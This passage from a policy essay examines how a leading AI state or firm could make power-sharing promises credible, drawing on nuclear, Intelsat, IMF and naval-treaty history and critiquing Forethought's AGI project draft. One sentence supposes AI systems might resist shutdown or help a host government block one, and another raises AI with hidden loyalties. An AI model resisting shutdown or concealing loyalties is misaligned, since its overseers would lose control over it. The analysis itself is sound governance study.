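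Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, American leaders refused to disarm without adequate controls because they wanted atomic bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe.

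Better diplomacy alone would probably not have overcome all this. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that success would have required much larger changes, such as equal military strength, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or a different Soviet leader. Wu puts more blame on the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed.

Wu's criticism is fair, since the Americans could have offered a more balanced order of steps. But a better offer would have helped only if Stalin was willing to forgo a bomb, and the evidence suggests he was not. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The Americans never made a better offer, so the documents cannot rule out that the Soviets would have answered one differently.

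Inspection was also a problem, and a fairer timetable could not have solved it. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where to attack the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

The United States did not attack before its nuclear monopoly ended, although some generals and commentators favoured doing so. The worked example helps to explain this, because an attack is attractive only if it would do the attacker little harm compared with the expected loss of power. A war would probably have let the Soviets occupy much of Europe. The Americans had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and they also lacked good information about Soviet nuclear sites.

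American overconfidence also helped to keep the peace. One American war plan assumed that the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in 1949. A leader that could predict the end of its lead more accurately might have been more dangerous. Better monitoring of rivals' progress in AI could likewise make a leader more dangerous, unless it also had some assurance about its position after its lead ended.

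Nuclear weapons eventually provided such an assurance without a treaty. Once a country could retaliate after any attack, further weapons added much less to its power, and a rival's growth threatened it less. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point where an advantage in AI would level off in this way. If there is none, a declining AI power would depend more on a guarantee from others.

### Shared data centres and divided models

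Forethought's proposed AGI project combines several ways to stop a leader from breaking its promises. Its draft treaty would be an interim agreement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, whoever controlled the project might no longer need anyone's consent by then, so the promise would have to be enforceable much earlier.

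The project would put half its data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights, or trained parameters, and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders, or six countries, would have to agree to decrypt the weights.

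Under these arrangements, other countries already hold something more than a promise. The balance of nuclear plants in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan was similar. Fearon notes a related practice in older European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

The kill switches would have to work even if the host government sent soldiers into the building to disable them. The weights would be harder to protect, because the host might copy them while a computer was using them to run the model. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only if that is technically feasible. The arrangement also assumes that the AI systems would not resist a shutdown or help the host prevent one.

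A kill switch also has a political weakness, because it can only destroy value. If the United States broke the agreement, the other founders could stop the project but could not recover their share of the benefits, and they would have to be willing to lose the AI too. If any founder could shut the project down alone, each could threaten to do so to demand better terms. If all the founders had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown directed at itself.

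### Suppliers that can stop supplying

Economic dependence could make the promise credible without soldiers or off-switches, as it largely did in the Intelsat negotiations. Forethought suggests that chip suppliers could likewise threaten to cut off a leader that refused to share control.

This assumes that the leader cannot replace its suppliers and that the suppliers will act together. A company or country that kept selling when the others stopped could charge a high price. The threat is also weaker once the leader has received the chips. Stopping deliveries would slow the construction of new data centres, but existing ones could keep running, possibly for long enough for the leader to design substitutes with AI's help. Intelsat's partners had more lasting influence, because every international call needed a foreign ground station.

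The proposal could weaken this threat further. Forethought lists guaranteed access to chips and faster production among the benefits that would persuade the United States to join. If suppliers delivered most of those chips at the start, they would lose their influence before the United States had to keep its promise. They would keep more influence by delivering the chips in smaller batches, each after a step towards shared control. The United States would then have to accept a slower build-up while it still believed it could go ahead alone.

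### What inspectors would have to see

Forethought's draft treaty would require members to get approval for any training run that used more than 10²⁷ calculations, and to accept oversight to show that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

A rule like this works only if training on such a scale cannot be hidden. Inspectors could look for large numbers of chips and heavy electricity use, but a developer with a more efficient algorithm might train a dangerous model below the threshold. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI, and the nuclear supply chain easier to control without disrupting the rest of industry.

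The conflict between openness and security would also return. An inspector who learns enough about a model to judge what it can do may also learn how to build it. Checking chips and electricity would reveal less about how to build the model, but also less about what it can do. The Soviets' objection would still apply to data centres that a rival might want to bomb.

Inspection has to give warning early enough for others to respond. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant from the international authority could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Someone who stole a finished AI model and already had the computers to run it could start using it almost at once. Leading AI developers are months apart, so inspectors who needed half a year to confirm a violation might report it after the balance of power had changed.

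Even a prompt warning does not force anyone to comply. In the two-year example, proof that the rising actor had transferred 20 units instead of the promised 30 would not recover the other 10. The leader, by then weaker, would still need a way to punish the breach.

### Treaties enforced by AI

AI systems could enforce the promise themselves. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make institutions far more stable than human ones. An institution could store detailed instructions without error and have AI systems follow them indefinitely. Human officials die, change their minds or reinterpret old rules, but the institution could check its AI systems against stored copies. The paper argues that such an institution might last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power supported it.

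A leader and a rising actor could use this stability to enforce a settlement. They could build an AI system together, instruct it to protect the agreed shares, and give it enough control over data centres or weapons to stop either side from taking more. In the two-year example, the system would give the leader its 30 units next year even if the rising actor no longer wanted to hand them over.

Such a treaty depends on people knowing how to make an AI system follow their instructions reliably, even in situations they did not foresee. Forethought's draft would forbid AI loyal to a single country or person, but neither government could rely on that rule unless it could check the system for hidden loyalties. A country with less advanced AI might have to trust inspection tools that its rival had built.

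The enforcing system would need more power than either party could use against it, and handing over that power creates its own commitment problem. Either the leader or a rising actor could delay the handover while its position improved, and by the time the system was ready, it might no longer need a deal. They could hand over control in stages, but at some point the system would become strong enough to overrule them, and that shift could be abrupt enough to make small steps stop working.

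### The danger of an unbreakable rule

If nobody can break a settlement, its members are also stuck with its mistakes. An AI system that reliably enforced votes allocated by population would still enforce them after one country had created 100 million digital residents. If votes were fixed instead, it would protect the original members even if their populations had shrunk to a tiny part of the total.

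Ordinary institutions can deal with such problems, though they often do so badly. India suspended its seat formula, and the UN changed who represented China without amending the Charter. A system that enforced the text by treating every departure from it as a violation would have blocked changes like these, along with attempts by powerful members to evade their obligations.

If the founders allowed amendments, they would have to decide who could make them. If every major power had to agree, a member that gained from a bad rule could keep it forever, with an AI system to defend its position. If a majority could amend everything, the rising actors might remove the guaranteed minimum that had persuaded the declining leader to sign.

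Giving the guarantee an expiry date does not remove this difficulty. In the two-year example, a guarantee that ended after the first year would be useless to the leader, who is not in danger until the second. Over a longer period, the side that expected to be weaker when the guarantee ended could again prefer to fight before it expired.

It would be safer to enforce less. In the example, the leader needed a guarantee of only 25 of next year's 100 units to make peace possible. A settlement could protect each party's survival, its territory and a modest minimum share, and leave the voting formula and the rest of the benefits open to negotiation. Mistakes in the protected part would still be hard to correct, and the parties would still disagree about how large the minimum should be. But the AI system would not also have to enforce a detailed voting formula that the founders chose before they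 knew how AI would change populations, economies or military power.

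## Does early accommodation settle a contest or postpone it?

A guaranteed minimum may stop a declining leader from fighting, but it doesn't determine what the rising actor will do with the share it has gained. In 1926 the League of Nations offered Germany, then recovering from defeat, a permanent seat on its Council. Brazil and Spain wanted permanent seats too. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* describes how the existing permanent members instead offered them "semi-permanent" seats that depended on election. Spain eventually stayed, but Brazil left and never returned. Germany took its seat but withdrew in 1933, after Hitler came to power. Japan, a permanent member from the start, gave notice that year that it would leave.

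Early accommodation can end in acceptance, with the rising actor defending the rules even when they work against its interests. It can also lead the rising actor to use its new position to demand a larger share than its growth would justify. Or it can only delay the contest, if the rising actor complies just until it is strong enough to leave.

| Outcome | What the rising actor does at the next review | What it does elsewhere |
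|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Asks for roughly what its growth would justify, and sometimes settles for less | Neglects its alternatives |
| Demands for more | Asks for much more, and blocks business until it gets it | Threatens to leave, and builds alternatives to make the threat credible |
| Delay | Cares little about the result | Prepares to manage without the institution, perhaps in secret |

While the rising actor is weak, it keeps the rules whether it accepts them or is only delaying a challenge, so the two are hard to tell apart. Its behaviour is more informative once it is strong enough to break the rules. Even then, one action can fit several explanations. China may have founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank to gain bargaining power, to prepare for a rival order, or simply to lend money. Stephen and Scherzinger (2026) try to reduce this ambiguity by setting out in advance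 what observers should see if China is building rival institutions.

### Japan's faster rise at the World Bank

Lipscy compares international institutions to firms. A firm with many competitors has to satisfy its customers, and an institution is under similar pressure if its members can easily get what they want elsewhere. Almost any country can give development aid alone or through another organisation, so a dissatisfied donor can credibly threaten to leave an aid institution. The IMF would be much harder to replace, because handling a financial crisis takes a lot of money at short notice, information about banks in many countries, and enough members to share the blame for unpopular conditions. Lipscy therefore expects aid institutions to adjust or lose members, while the IMF can resist change and remain important.

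The IMF and the World Bank make a good test of Lipscy's theory because they have the same members and very similar rules but work in different policy areas. His article *Explaining Institutional Change* reports that bargaining outcomes in the two have "diverged sharply", as the theory predicts. His book extends the argument to other areas, including collective security and the management of the internet.

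Japan is his main example of a rising power. In 1980 it had the world's second-largest economy but ranked fifth in IMF votes, as he told the Stanford News Service. Japanese officials campaigned for larger shares in the IMF and the World Bank and threatened to withhold money. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but in 1988 it was still fifth at the IMF, with 4.7 percent of quotas. According to the IMF's *Fund Finances*, G7 finance ministers agreed in May 1990 to raise Japan's share to 6.1 percent, tying it with Germany for second place, and the change took effect in November 1992.

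The World Bank's *Criteria for Selective Capital Increases* (1980), a memorandum to its directors, helps to explain the eight-year difference. The Bank normally changed a member's share only after the Fund had changed that member's quota. The memorandum recommended moving faster for countries that gave the Bank special support, such as long-term loans or exceptional contributions to its fund for the poorest countries. Its clearest example was an increase the Bank authorised for Japan in 1979. The memorandum denied that such increases were a "reward" for services, but they went to countries that could have withheld money.

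No general increase in IMF quotas, the usual occasion for moving shares, took effect between 1983 and 1992, largely because the United States saw no need for one. That explains part of the gap, but the 1983 increase had been an opportunity to correct Japan's position, and it lifted Japan's share only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent. South Korea's experience also suggests that money mattered. Its director argued in the next review that Korea's quota was even further out of line with the formula than Japan's, but the request failed. Creditors who sympathised did not want to support Korea without also supporting a similar request from Iran.

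### From challenger to defender

Once Japan had its new votes, it mostly acted as if it accepted the international order. Lipscy (2020), in *Japan and International Organizations in the Liberal International Order*, calls it a largely reformist power that worked within the rules. Japan has since become more assertive. It withheld money from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in a dispute over documents about the Nanking Massacre, and in 2018 it announced that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. Neither dispute was about Japan's rank among the great powers.

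Japan's extra votes do not fully explain its acceptance. It relied on the United States for its defence throughout the period, and it had already been patient while its share was too small. The case is good evidence that leverage speeds up accommodation, but weaker evidence that accommodation produces acceptance.

Japan's acceptance also created an obstacle for China. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, draw on more than a dozen interviews with Bank staff and directors. One informant told them that Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea" than let China overtake it. The United States also prefers Japan in second place, because Japan usually votes with it. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe the same reluctance at the IMF.

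| Share of World Bank votes | United States | Japan | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 16.34% | 7.84% | 2.78% | 2.78% |
| After the 2010 reform | 15.98% | 6.89% | 4.45% | 2.93% |
| After the 2018 reform | 15.87% | 6.83% | 5.71% | 2.93% |

China's share doubled, but these figures still don't fit Lipscy's theory well. China had good alternatives for giving aid, including its own new bank, yet its share at the World Bank is smaller than the 6.08 percent it has at the IMF. Vestergaard and Wade blame rivalry between the United States and China, along with a rule that lets any shareholder avoid dilution by buying enough new shares to keep its percentage. In 2016 the members agreed on a formula that gave 80 percent of the weight to GDP and 20 percent to contributions for the poorest countries. The 2018 reform moved only half a percentage point from rich countries to developing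 ones as a group, and the 2020 review moved nothing.

Lipscy could reply that the World Bank failed to adjust and China took some of its business elsewhere, which his theory allows. But a theory that fits both adjustment and departure is more useful for identifying who has leverage than for predicting whether the other members will give way.

### When do established powers give way?

Kruck and Zangl (2019), in *Trading privileges for support*, look at the same bargain from the side of the established powers, which give a rising power more privileges in return for help with running the institution. They call this strategic co-optation. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, China provided money that helped stabilise the IMF and received more votes.

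Kruck and Zangl argue that such a deal requires a fundamental challenge to the institution's authority or its ability to do its job. A deal is more likely if the rising power is willing and able to help, and if the parties can overcome opposition from others who would lose. Britain removed one such obstacle in 1989 by offering to absorb about half the cost of Japan's larger IMF quota. At the World Bank, nobody has overcome Japan's opposition. The theory is plausible, but Kruck and Zangl illustrate it with examples and do not test it systematically. A fundamental challenge is also easier to recognise after the established powers have conceded.

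Rising powers do not always offer help. *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* (Kruck and Zangl, 2020) also considers threats, public shaming and sincere persuasion. In 2012 China used the threat of withdrawing from the IMF's efforts to contain the financial crisis to get more even-handed monitoring of members' economies. In 2008 India instead offered to accept international nuclear safeguards in return for de facto recognition as a nuclear power. Threats can win a larger concession than offers of help, which may leave the other side with the better terms, but threats also make the talks more likely to fail.

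Co-optation leaves the newcomer with less authority than the established powers. In 2008 the Group of Seven (G7), the club of large industrial democracies, agreed to upgrade the wider G20 to a meeting of national leaders, including those of Brazil, India and China, but the G7 also kept meeting separately. A newcomer in this position still has something to ask for, so the concession can either satisfy it or encourage it to seek more. *Cooptation in great power rivalries* (2025) finds that co-optation can worsen a rivalry or tame it, depending on the conditions.

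### Five, five and three

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the relative strength of the main naval powers in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy had smaller limits. The treaty's preamble, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" as one of its aims.

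Many Japanese officers wanted Japan to be allowed 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted the lower figure because the Americans would have to cut their fleet too, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Japan also won a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands.

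The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships and gave Japan better terms for some of them. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* puts Japan's limits at 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light cruisers, about 60 and 70 percent of the American figures. Japan also got equality in submarines, but these concessions did not satisfy Japanese opponents of naval limits. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, in November 1930, and by 1934 the government was demanding full equality. It gave notice that December, and both treaties lapsed on 31 December 1936, as Time had reported they would.

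Japan's demands had grown faster than its power. By most estimates, its economy was about a sixth the size of America's in 1922 and about a fifth in 1934, so a ratio of 60 percent was generous to Japan. At least one senior officer, Yamamoto Isoroku, who had worked at the embassy in Washington, understood this. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, he wanted to stay in the treaty because the United States could outbuild Japan by more than 5 to 3. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised a naval expansion of about 70 percent.

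An outdated ratio therefore does not explain the breakdown. The ratio publicly marked Japan as inferior, which gave hardliners a grievance and helped them discredit the moderates who had signed. But the Depression, the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and a series of political murders did more to change who governed Japan. A government set on expansion in China would probably have rejected any limit that left the American fleet able to interfere.

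The treaty may not deserve much credit for the restraint of the 1920s either. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty endorsed decisions governments had already made at home. Since 1919, for example, Britain had based its military budgets on the assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years.

### Six seats to five

In Lebanon the fixed ratio did become outdated. Under the unwritten National Pact of 1943, the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister would be a Sunni Muslim, and parliament would have six Christian members for every five Muslims. The ratio was based on a 1932 census that found slightly more Christians than Muslims.

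Lebanon has not held another official census. Muslims had higher birth rates and Christians emigrated in larger numbers, and by the 1970s most observers thought Muslims outnumbered Christians. Christian leaders had good reason to avoid a count that might confirm a Muslim majority. A fixed share can thus discourage people from collecting the evidence needed to correct it.

Civil war broke out in April 1975 and killed perhaps 150,000 people over fifteen years. Muslim and left-wing parties had demanded political reform, and the ratio was one of their complaints. In February 1976 President Suleiman Frangieh announced a Syrian-backed plan to divide the seats equally, but the fighting continued for another fourteen years, which suggests that the ratio was not the main cause of the war.

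By then the war was about much more than parliament. Palestinian armed groups had moved their main base to Lebanon after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971, and the Lebanese disagreed violently about whether to let them fight Israel from there. Syria and Israel sent in troops. The ratio probably did the most harm earlier, by making peaceful reform harder while the state was still strong enough to carry it out.

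The Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats and transferred much of the president's power to the cabinet. The new ratio was also fixed, and it probably still gave Muslims less than their share of the population. It has lasted, perhaps because an equal split does not depend on a count that either side can challenge. But Syrian troops also stayed in Lebanon until 2005, so the ratio alone did not keep the peace. The agreement's promise to phase out religious quotas remains unfulfilled.

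### Do flexible constitutions last longer?

Two breakdowns with so many causes cannot show whether adjustable settlements generally last longer. National constitutions provide a much larger sample. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half last more than nineteen years. In later work reported by The Local, Ginsburg and Melton find that only 14 of about 900 constitutions have reached the age of 100.

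Research links a constitution's longevity to three features of its design: inclusion, flexibility and specificity. Inclusion means that much of the population has a say in making the constitution and in political life under it. Flexibility means that people can adapt it through amendment or reinterpretation, and specificity means that it is detailed. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* reports that constitutions tend to last longer if they are fairly easy to amend and if courts can review laws against them. Norway's parliament can amend the country's constitution, which dates from 1814, but can vote on a proposal only after the next general election.

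These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A country with few deep divisions may find it easy both to agree on a flexible constitution and to keep it. A country that expects trouble may write a rigid one to protect its minorities, then lose it to the trouble it expected. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), an early version of the study, also found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, whoever designed them. The conclusion of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* attributes a constitution's lifespan to many interacting factors. The US Constitution is an exception to the pattern. It is short and very hard to amend, and its makers excluded most adults, yet it has been in force since 1789.

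The findings are also difficult to apply to states because a constitution usually has courts and police behind it, while a settlement among great powers has neither. A text can also outlast any real agreement about it, as the UN Charter's list of permanent members has.

### What is a delay worth?

A settlement that only postpones a contest can still be worthwhile. Suppose two powers face a 20 percent chance of war over AI this year, and the war would do 100 units of damage, so the expected damage is 20 units. If they postpone the contest for five years, their weapons will be more powerful and a war would do 150 units of damage. Postponing then lowers the expected damage only if it brings the chance of war below about 13 percent.

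The case for delay is that both sides could learn things that make war or an accident less likely. Inspectors could develop ways to check what a data centre is doing without copying the model inside it. Safety researchers could work out how to tell whether an AI system will follow its instructions. This knowledge would help whichever side was ahead, so neither would have much reason to keep it from the other. Each year that both governments kept their promises would also give each some evidence that the other is reliable.

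Early accommodation could just postpone the contest, because the challenger could use the time to get stronger and then make the same demands with a better chance of winning. Hardliners could also replace the leaders who made the agreement, as they did in Japan. If the side with the AI lead expects this, it may prefer to act before its advantage disappears.

In AI, much depends on whether the settlement slows the contest or only shares its benefits. Giving a rival a seat on a governing board does not slow its research. The naval treaty tied Japan's share to a limit on everyone's ships, so it restrained the battleship race for some years. A comparable AI agreement would have to limit both sides' training of new models.

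Even if an agreement paused larger training runs, research into better algorithms might continue in secret, and chips could pile up. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, a developer coming out of a three-year pause could immediately attempt a training run eight times as large as before. Such a jump could shift power abruptly, which is what makes a preventive attack most tempting. The danger would be smaller if the agreement also limited the stock of chips or raised the permitted size of training runs in steps.

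Delay is most promising when the limits bind both sides, inspectors can check them, and the safety work has a realistic chance of success before the limits end. It is most dangerous when only the leader slows down, or when the challenger can make its most important gains where inspectors cannot see them. A government would also need to judge whether the delay was being used well. More thorough inspections and more reliable safety tests would be good signs. Continued compliance would be weaker evidence while the challenger still depended on foreign chips, because it would not yet be in a position to break the agreement. A challenger that developed its own chips might be preparing to leave the agreement, or it might only fear losing its suppliers.

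A country's outside options would depend on the type of AI agreement and on how far the country trails the leader. If an institution only provided access to AI, a dissatisfied country could switch to an open-weight model, so the institution would be under pressure to adjust, as Lipscy expects of aid institutions. An agreement to limit training would be harder to replace, but a country a few months behind the leader might still prefer to leave and race. A country years behind would not have that option, so it might accept poor terms for a long time, and the other parties could easily mistake its weakness for consent.

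## What adjustment could a leading AI state or firm build in?

A leading state that wanted its settlement to adjust to later power shifts could start from the philosopher William MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint AGI project, published by Forethought. MacAskill, who calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", made the draft concrete so that others could find its faults, and he is sure that many of the specifics are wrong.

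Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes an international AGI project that the United States would run from day to day. The core idea is to give other countries real influence over only a few decisions, which should make the plan easier for the United States to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

Equity determines votes. The United States gets 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. They split half of it equally and half by population. Later members can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

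Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, and these include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting the principles the AI follows, deploying a model, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

A rising actor can gain votes without an amendment by buying equity, until the 23 percent runs out. Population growth would also help, but very little. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so if every country were in good standing, its part of the reserved equity would come to less than 0.9 percent of all equity. A seat on the project's board requires more than 1 percent of the investment. One advantage of the small pool is that a country could never gain more than 5 percent of the equity by creating billions of digital residents.

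### A two-thirds majority for one country

Companies and individuals can buy equity in the project and share its profits, but they get no votes. This is a problem because the treaty counts its two-thirds majority by share of the votes. If companies bought all of the 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carried votes, or 67.5 percent, which would give it a two-thirds majority on its own.

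It is also unclear whether the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The general rule ties votes to equity, but the treaty mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. The table shows both readings.

| Who holds the 23 percent | Does the reserved 10 percent vote? | US share of votes | All founders' share | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
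| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The United States has at least two-thirds of the votes as long as voting equity is no more than 78 percent of the total. This would be true on the first day, before any company had bought a share, because the project sells the 23 percent in stages. To end the American supermajority, other countries would need to buy just over 1 percentage point of the equity if the reserved equity carries votes, or more than 11 points if it does not.

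MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so the United States would need the consent of five of the other eight. The treaty text in the appendix leaves this requirement out, probably by mistake, since MacAskill wants real constraints on American power over the most important decisions. Amendments are major decisions too, so under the treaty as written, the United States could start with enough votes to rewrite it by itself.

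The simplest fix is to put the founders' rule into the treaty. The founders could instead measure two-thirds against all the equity, whoever holds it, so the United States would always need another 14.7 points. But if companies held the 23 percent and the reserved equity carried no votes, those points could come only from the other founders, who have 15, and any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. Requiring 8 or 10 points from other members, through a rule like the one in Intelsat's interim agreement, would constrain the United States without giving every small founder a veto.

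The founders' rule has its own weakness because it gives a fixed share to nine named countries. If chipmaking moved elsewhere, the four that MacAskill chose for their place in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would keep their say over major decisions. A country that became important to the supply chain could get the same say only through an amendment, which the United States or any four founders could block.

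### The missing default

The draft leaves most of the adjustment to a second negotiation, due within five years of AGI or by 2045 at the latest. The fixed year is useful because governments might disagree about whether AGI had arrived. An expert committee would decide if necessary, but the draft does not specify who appoints it. The appointment is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose the experts who determine when the five years begin.

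The draft also has no fallback if the second negotiation fails. The interim terms might continue, as Intelsat's would have. The United States would then keep its 52 percent and its power to block any amendment, so it would have little reason to concede anything.

If the interim terms instead lapsed, the members would no longer have an agreed owner for the models or an agreed ban on training outside the project, while half of the project's computers would still be on American soil. This too would probably suit the United States better than most of its partners, unless the partners' kill switches and parts of the model weights still gave them some leverage.

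The founders could write a better default. For example, the American vote could fall to 40 percent, the cap in Intelsat's final agreement, unless the members agreed on something else by the deadline. The United States could still block major decisions but could no longer make ordinary ones alone. To keep more votes, it would have to offer the other members something in return.

The United States might refuse to sign such a treaty. Part of MacAskill's case to the country is that his plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI", and a scheduled loss of votes would weaken that appeal. As with Intelsat, it would probably agree only if it already expected its lead to shrink.

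### A convention that starts at a threshold

A date for renegotiating control of a technology is hard to choose when nobody knows how soon the technology will arrive. Another proposal in the Forethought series would instead start talks when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and to convene other nations to draft treaties.

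A panel of experts would decide whether AI had crossed the threshold, guided by technical tests and by investment and economic figures. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well. The delegates would discuss limits on further AI development, new weapons, claims to resources in space, and what rights, if any, digital beings should have.

The timing is the best part of the idea. MacAskill wants the threshold to be late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion may be close, but early enough that no country is far more powerful than the rest. The leading country might still have a reason to bargain then.

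A month is very short, though. The Bretton Woods conference followed two years of preparation, and Intelsat's second negotiation took 27 months. Delegates might work faster with AI, and they could extend the convention, but legislatures would still have to ratify the treaties, which could take years.

The default outcome also favours the leader, because American developers could go back to work with most of their lead intact if the delegates failed to agree within the month. Even if Chinese developers kept working during that month, they would close only about a third of the three-month gap that Raschka measured in December 2026, and China would lose its place at the convention.

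MacAskill recognises that the United States would probably make the final decisions, and that it might soon be too powerful for anyone to hold it to the treaties. He answers that the United States might keep them anyway, or that the treaties could provide for enforcement, for instance by moving further AI development into an international project. Enforcement is the stronger answer, but governments could hardly design such a project in a month, so they would need a plan like Intelsat for AGI to be ready beforehand.

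The experts might also struggle to say when AI had crossed the threshold. The AI company Anthropic has used such thresholds since 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

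Anthropic's threshold for automated research is close to the one a convention would need. In February 2026 the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records revisions in April and July. One difficulty was how to treat a case where AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company decided that this would not cross the threshold. A panel of experts might decide otherwise, and a government that did not want to pause could easily find reasons to dispute the panel's verdict.

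### Selling shares in AGI

A leading firm could build in adjustment through the stock market. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation while investors worldwide buy their shares. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 percent per country. Bostrom thinks the present system is already fairly close to this.

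The shares could carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom's illustration has three classes, A, B and C, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy class A, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The company could give class C shares to its founders and other key parties.

The number of shares in each class matters as much as the votes per share. The table shows an invented company with a billion shares.

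| Class | Number of shares | Votes per share | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 1 | 90% | 31.1% |
| B | 99 million | 10 | 9.9% | 34.3% |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 34.6% |

A rising country that could buy only class A shares would reach the 20 percent limit at 200 million shares, which would give it 6.9 percent of the votes. The holders of class C shares would have five times as many votes while owning a thousandth of the company.

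Within these limits, a share market avoids the main problem with quota reviews and amendments, because existing members do not have to agree to a change. A country that wants more votes only has to find shareholders willing to sell.

But the market adjusts to wealth, which is only one kind of power. A country with advanced chip factories or a strong army gains no votes unless it buys shares, and their price would probably rise as AGI came closer. If AGI then produced most of the world's new wealth, existing shareholders would be best able to buy more, and the market could protect the first investors from rising actors.

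Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but compares this with a project owned solely by the US government, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. He measures the inequality of each using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American national project, even if every American had an equal stake.

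This is a good reply to people who want to nationalise AGI on grounds of fairness, but it barely addresses control, which could be much more concentrated than ownership. Three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in the large American firms that make up the S&P 500. Special share classes would concentrate the votes further.

### Could the host government take control?

Votes in a company give shareholders little control if the government of its home country can override them. The US government can already stop an AI company from deploying a product, require it to put government orders first, and block or restrict foreign investment on security grounds. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be a more tempting target for nationalisation than an arms manufacturer, because it might make enormous profits and employ few people, and the public might blame it for job losses.

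Bostrom lists several possible defences. The government could promise not to nationalise the company, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages that the data centres needed to keep running. If twelve governments held keys and the data centres needed messages from five of them, any eight could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages.

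Private ownership adds another defence against seizure, because influential Americans who owned shares would lose money if the company were seized and might use their influence to prevent it. Bostrom compares this to the way multinational companies take on prominent local families as partners in countries where legal protection is uncertain.

The defence would fail if the government treated its own citizens differently from foreigners. It could pay American shareholders generously and take only the foreign shares, which would leave the Americans with little reason to object. The government would be most tempted to do this when AGI was about to give its owner decisive power, which is also when foreign shareholders would most need protection. A later Congress could also repeal a law against nationalisation.

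Bostrom argues that a stake in the American companies might make China's own AI effort somewhat smaller or less urgent, but he does not expect shares alone to persuade a rival such as China to give up its projects. China might fear that the United States would keep the best systems for itself, however many shares Chinese investors owned. He intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence. Its great practical advantage is that it can start without a negotiated treaty.

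### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

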